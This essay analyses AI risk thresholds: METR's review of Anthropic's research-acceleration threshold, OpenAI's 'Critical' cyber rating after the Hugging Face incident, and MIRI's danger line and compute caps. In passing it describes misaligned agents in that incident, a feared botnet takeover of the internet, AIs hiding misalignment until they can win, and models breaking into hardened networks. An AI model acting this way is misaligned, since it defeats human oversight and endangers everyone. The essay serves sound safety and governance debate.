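Anthropic's threshold does include a number, and in 2026 the company's models came close enough to it for the details to matter. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic used provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating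 it.

In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

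Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public one could easily imagine a figure of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review describes the threshold as an early warning and says those models had plausibly already crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

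METR published this review on November 5 together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

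The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
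| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The data therefore can't show whether Anthropic is above or below two. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

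The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Mowshowitz says adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

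Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest progress the company had seen over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. METR's main figure instead uses the rate for a whole nineteen-month period. If the fastest qualifying stretch had been 20 per cent faster than that, for example, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2).

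Benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complicated real-world work. This matters less for deciding whether Anthropic met its own threshold, which concerns progress in AI's overall capabilities, than for predicting their effects on the world. But a model could improve quickly on tasks with clear answers and slowly on everything else, and its overall progress would then depend on how the two were weighted.

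### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the result.

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for faster progress. Companies also use computing power to run experiments, and if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, companies have a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and research compute makes progress twice as fast, while doubling labour alone makes it 1.46 times as fast. The extra labour would then account for just under half of the speed-up. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below 50 per cent once we account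 for research compute.

The distinction between progress from automation and progress from extra computers matters for policy, even if one could argue that AI deserves some credit for the computers because it led Anthropic to buy them. If experiments need so much computing power, governments could slow progress by limiting it. The distinction may not matter for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation *plausibly* account for a *substantial* part of the doubling. Both 40 and 80 per cent could count as substantial.

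Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version. After reading the public report alongside Anthropic's policy, she concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 6, 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather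 than on what we have observed from current models".

The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It also wrote that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers. Zinner notes that these statements about a single model are compatible with the determination, which concerns where the company's research is heading.

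Developers have good reason to consider their expectations as well as benchmark results when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waits for a clear trend will make its safety decisions too late.

But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. Its forecasts for future models were among the evidence METR couldn't publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk and disclose when they depended on redacted material. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

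The word "expect" also leaves room for judgement, because the policy doesn't specify whether the average or the most likely outcome should count. Suppose Anthropic's forecasters thought there was a 40 per cent chance of progress at three times the old rate and a 60 per cent chance of progress at one and a half times. The average would be 2.1 times the old rate, which is above the threshold, but the most likely result would be below it.

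The determination didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. It had already begun some of the work it had planned for this point, including its ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April. In October it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. That goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used the biological ones, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic can find the weaknesses in all its safeguards.

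It isn't clear which of the policy's stricter rules now apply. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. The two promises to delay also concern such models. But Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, and that its newest released model probably hasn't crossed it. It could conclude that no existing model is highly capable and that these rules don't apply yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to interpret the policy in such cases.

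One of Anthropic's promises to delay also covers a highly capable model that it will "imminently develop", so the promise could already apply. It would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a similar model. Anthropic would rarely have such evidence, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI leads. This would make it easier for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had applied its definition fairly, although Anthropic would still write the definition.

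### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI reached Critical, the top level of its cybersecurity scale, a few months before Anthropic's announcement. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help: find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

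In the summer of 2026, after tests of Astra and consultation with experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Applying a threshold when it can't be ruled out is cautious. If OpenAI's staff had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Astra was Critical, they couldn't have ruled it out, but a company that waited until it was more likely than not would have given the model a lower rating.

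The decision came around the time OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different unreleased model. In August the company tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. While it strengthened its safeguards, it also paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

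So the threshold coincided with a real interruption, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and pausing one training run, even the largest, falls short of that. OpenAI decides what those safeguards are and when they are good enough, and it was revising the rules just as one of its models reached the Critical level. A company has the strongest incentive to weaken a policy when it first applies to a real case, though that may also be the best time to improve it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also rated Critical.

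Whether outside tests show that a model meets the definition depends on what "well-defended" means. The UK AI Security Institute said that its results on the Zero Energy network supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the network had no active defenders, and GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. If secure, up-to-date software is enough to make a target well-defended, the institute's results are good evidence that the models meet at least the second part of the definition, but if the target also needs people who notice an intruder and respond, the results don't settle the question.

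## MIRI's line and the developers' thresholds compared

Developers set thresholds in their frameworks to decide when to act. A company can move a threshold that turns out to be in the wrong place, as Anthropic did when it dropped its sixfold margin. MIRI's danger line is a premise in its argument against building more powerful AI until people know how to align it. The line doesn't specify what to do about any particular model, and a mistake about where it lies could kill everyone.

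Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) describes two of the abilities people need to develop AI safely. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.) *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous development is becoming, and *capability restraint* is the ability to steer development or hold it back. The thresholds in developers' frameworks are mainly tools for risk evaluation. MIRI doubts that anyone can evaluate the risk well enough, and wants restraint now.

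### Point by point

| | Framework thresholds | MIRI's danger line |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A model can do some named thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon | A misaligned AI could take over, counting any power it could gain before people stopped it |
| Measurement | Tests, surveys and expert judgement | No direct test, because the answer depends on the world's defences as well as the AI |
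| Safety margin | Meant as early warnings, but the distance to disaster is unknown | None in the line itself; MIRI proposes a separate cap on computing power |
| Who judges | The company, with some outside review | Nobody |
| If the location is unknown | The company decides whether to treat the threshold as met | Stop well short |

A company can correct a badly placed threshold only if the danger line comes after it. Suppose a developer could rate its models from 1 to 10 and put its threshold at 6. If the danger line is at 9, the developer can discover at 7 that its safeguards are too weak, and fix them. If the line is at 5, the developer will cross it before reaching the threshold, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake. METR calls Anthropic's research threshold an early warning, which assumes that the threshold comes before the danger line. That may well be right, but nobody can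 confirm it without knowing roughly where the danger line is.

MIRI and the AI companies both use vague terms. The companies could fix most of theirs by choosing definitions, but no one would know where MIRI's danger line is, however carefully MIRI defined it.

Vagueness also causes different problems for the developers' thresholds and MIRI's line. A company that has to interpret its own threshold can use a vague word to put off an expensive decision. Vagueness barely weakens MIRI's advice to stay far from the line, because people can follow that advice without knowing exactly where the line is. It is a bigger problem when MIRI has to say whether a well-behaved model counts as evidence, and the insulation charge applies there.

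Developers also can't say at what point the danger they are trying to avoid begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes to gain an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", but he doesn't say what those levels are.

### The case for a rough test

Developers can argue that their thresholds are useful if they prompt precautions in time, even if they sometimes give false alarms and don't mark the point at which catastrophe becomes possible. For example, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. It didn't need to know how close Astra was to being able to take over the world.

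Developers can also learn from models that are closer to the line. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now wants to slow progress without halting it, so that companies have time to align and safeguard each model and outside evaluators can check their work.

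Amodei is also more specific than MIRI about the near future. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hacked machines. Anyone can check by September 2027 whether AIs have gained that ability, though a slowdown or better defences might prevent them from gaining it.

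But slowing down helps only if it buys enough time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an auditor check, and shift most of it away from making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. One of their two examples is MIRI's proposed agreement, also called Plan S.

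### The *Titan*'s strain gauges

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the case for measurement with the story of OceanGate in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on their book's website. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, two and a half miles down, in *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company answered that acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give a warning first.

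In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull. He said monitoring wasn't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people on board until somebody had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him.

On July 15, 2022, passengers on *Titan* heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. In retrospect, this probably meant the hull was close to collapse, but nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble. On June 18, 2023, it imploded and killed everyone aboard, including the company's co-founder, Stockton Rush.

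Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in Rush's position. The developers have plenty of measurements but no theory of how an AI's thoughts will change as it gets smarter, so they don't know which measurements indicate danger or how to respond to them. For example, nobody can tell how much of the models' violent behaviour in laboratory tests is role-play, so the behaviour is easy to dismiss.

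The uneventful dives after July 2022 are the most worrying part of the comparison because they made the reading look harmless, just as a series of uneventful releases can make a threshold look too strict. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold, but didn't commit to slowing down.

But the passengers could have survived without anyone having a full theory of carbon fibre. OceanGate could have decided in advance to keep *Titan* out of the water after any permanent change in strain until somebody had scanned the hull. The developers describe their thresholds in the same way, as rough tests that trigger action. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that outside experts had guessed the technical problems beforehand, so OceanGate failed partly because it refused to listen to people who understood the danger.

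A rule like this would have worked by keeping people out of the submersible. Most framework thresholds trigger reports and safeguards, so they protect people only if the safeguards work. AI developers also have no equivalent of Lochridge's scan. Interpretability researchers are trying to provide one, but they can't yet inspect a model and tell whether it would still behave well if it became much more powerful.

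### A ladder in the dark

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top one. If anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung it is. A company that is the only one to stop loses the money and may still die if a rival keeps climbing.

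The ladder analogy is more pessimistic than the story of *Titan* because it includes no warning, whereas *Titan*'s gauges did give one. Barak objected in his essay that experience with AI so far doesn't support this picture. He expects a growing series of failures first, so on his view developers would have warnings and could stop when the failures got worse. If misaligned AIs can hide until they are able to win, the ladder is the better comparison.

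### MIRI's proposed limits

MIRI proposes to stop advancing AI capabilities without first finding out exactly where they become too dangerous. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is almost the same as MIRI's danger line.

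Inspectors would never have to decide whether a system met that definition. The agreement's first article bans all activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because it is "not clear where the point-of-no-return might be". The agreement also presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

The training limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

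| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
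| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as much computing. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they don't expect AIs below it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves room for algorithms to improve.

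The lower limit is meant to avoid restricting hobbyists, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The limit on further training exists because developers have already released many larger models to the public. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could prevent large modifications.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. The chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run the size of GPT-4's, which used more than 10²⁵, would take at least twenty years. The chip limit therefore makes it very slow to break the training limit with a single hidden cluster.

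The book suggests a tighter limit of eight of the most advanced chips from 2024. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. They argue that a limit set too low stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while one set too high "means everyone dies". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, doubles the limit to 16 chips, which it calls "likely still safe for some time yet", and describes many of its figures as guesses.

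MIRI would prefer to limit what AIs can do, as the developers' thresholds try to. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until it is trained, and according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, that might be too late. Developers can estimate the FLOP for a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check the total by monitoring the chips.

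However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small training run with good data and algorithms can produce a more capable model than a larger run with bad ones, and MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. The OceanGate argument therefore applies to MIRI's limits too, because MIRI has no theory of how much computing power is dangerous. MIRI can reply that it takes much less theory to set a low limit than to judge how far a flawed system can safely be scaled.

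### Changes in 2026

MIRI has since changed one of these rules. An evader could have hidden thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and trained a model across all of them over the internet. The agreement already banned this, but inspectors who found one group would have had trouble proving what it was for. One of the team's researchers built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work. As a result, the rule now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), evaders would now need five times as many groups, at nearly twice the cost.

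This change makes the limits harder to evade and doesn't reflect a new view of where the danger lies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same limits on training and the same 16-chip threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in conference proceedings in July, under the same title. They still thought it would be sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

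Under the agreement, a technical body would test new models and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for thirty days. After that, either the American or the Chinese government could veto the change, even if the director had tightened the limit because of an alarming test. Like companies judging their own thresholds, the two governments would be competing with each other while they judged the limits, but neither could loosen them without the other's consent.

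### Why the cap is a safety margin

MIRI deliberately set its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP far below today's most advanced models, which it says "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The cap is therefore not an estimate of the danger line, and the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above it by mid-2025 don't refute it.

It can be sensible to cap training runs below a size that has already been completed safely, because better algorithms make a fixed FLOP limit less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in two years' time would be as capable as a run using nine times as much computing today, and a hundredfold safety margin would last about four years.

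The hundredfold margin might not last nearly that long. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to catch up with existing models might be falling by a factor of 60 a year, which would use up the margin in just over a year. To slow this decline, the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after November 2025, and the longer governments wait, the less protection the same cap provides.

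The cap still depends on one judgement about where the danger line is. MIRI says the world would be gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement, isn't enough to train a superintelligence. So MIRI gives a rough lower bound for the line but can't say how much higher the line is.

### Ten steps

Suppose AI will cross the danger line at one of the next ten steps in capability, and each step is equally likely. The chance of crossing it at the first step is 10 per cent, and the chance of crossing it within the first five is 50 per cent. If the first five steps turn out to be harmless, only five possible positions are left, so the chance of crossing the line at the sixth step rises to 20 per cent.

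The same numbers show why companies might keep climbing the ladder. At the first rung, a company has a 90 per cent chance of multiplying its money by five, so its expected winnings are 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 times what it has now. Even with two possible positions left, they are 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times. A company that treated killing everyone as no worse than going bankrupt would therefore climb nine rungs, although it would have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving them all.

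An AI past the line might still be aligned, so crossing it wouldn't necessarily be fatal. If alignment methods had a 50 per cent chance of working past the line, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 per cent for one step and 25 per cent for five. MIRI thinks the methods are much more likely to fail than this assumes. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so someone can support their agreement without accepting MIRI's forecast of 90 per cent or more.

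### Would this have stopped GPT-2?

Nobody knew where the line was in 2019 either. Someone could have used the same reasoning to stop work on GPT-2, and then no later model would have been built. If MIRI's cap had been in force by 2022, it would have banned GPT-4, which hasn't killed anyone. People would have lost the benefits of these models and the chance to study them, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have lost most of the examples of strange behaviour they now cite as evidence for their theory.

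The ten-step example also assumes that the line is somewhere in the next ten steps, so each harmless step raises the risk of the next one. Under other assumptions, a long record of harmless models can be reassuring. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every step carries a 10 per cent risk or that every step carries a 0.1 per cent risk. The risk of the first step is then about 5 per cent. After ten harmless steps, the probability that the person should give to the higher risk falls to 26 per cent, and the risk of the next step falls to about 2.7 per cent.

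So MIRI needs some reason to think the line may be close, besides not knowing where it is. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. Drivers can't stop for every patch of fog, but they should if they have seen signs for a cliff. MIRI's best answer to the objection is that there is now evidence the line may be close. When it explained its limits in November 2025, companies had begun saying they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Neither was true of GPT-2. The evidence became stronger in 2026, when models broke into hardened networks and took on a growing share of AI research.

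Researchers would also lose less from a halt now than they would have from one in 2019. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models, including those above the cap, so researchers would still have access to much of what Amodei called a gold mine. His objection to a pause in 2023 therefore doesn't apply to one today, and he now favours slowing down.

MIRI accepts that it may stop AI too early. It quotes a saying that people can react to exponential change only too early or too late. MIRI notes that a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. A cap set early enough to prevent disaster will usually be lower than necessary, so MIRI should expect a few harmless models to exceed it.

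But stopping early could mean giving up very large benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. MIRI's governance team accepts that a cap set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and says the halt might last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about hampering a few people is reasonable for a limit on privately owned chips, but it greatly understates what would be lost by halting the whole field.

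Because that loss would be so large, it's important to know when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a strong alignment field that has solved problems for years and established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers would have to build that record on systems below the cap, so the team accepts that evidence from Before could eventually justify going further. It hasn't said how many years of success would be enough, or who would have to agree.
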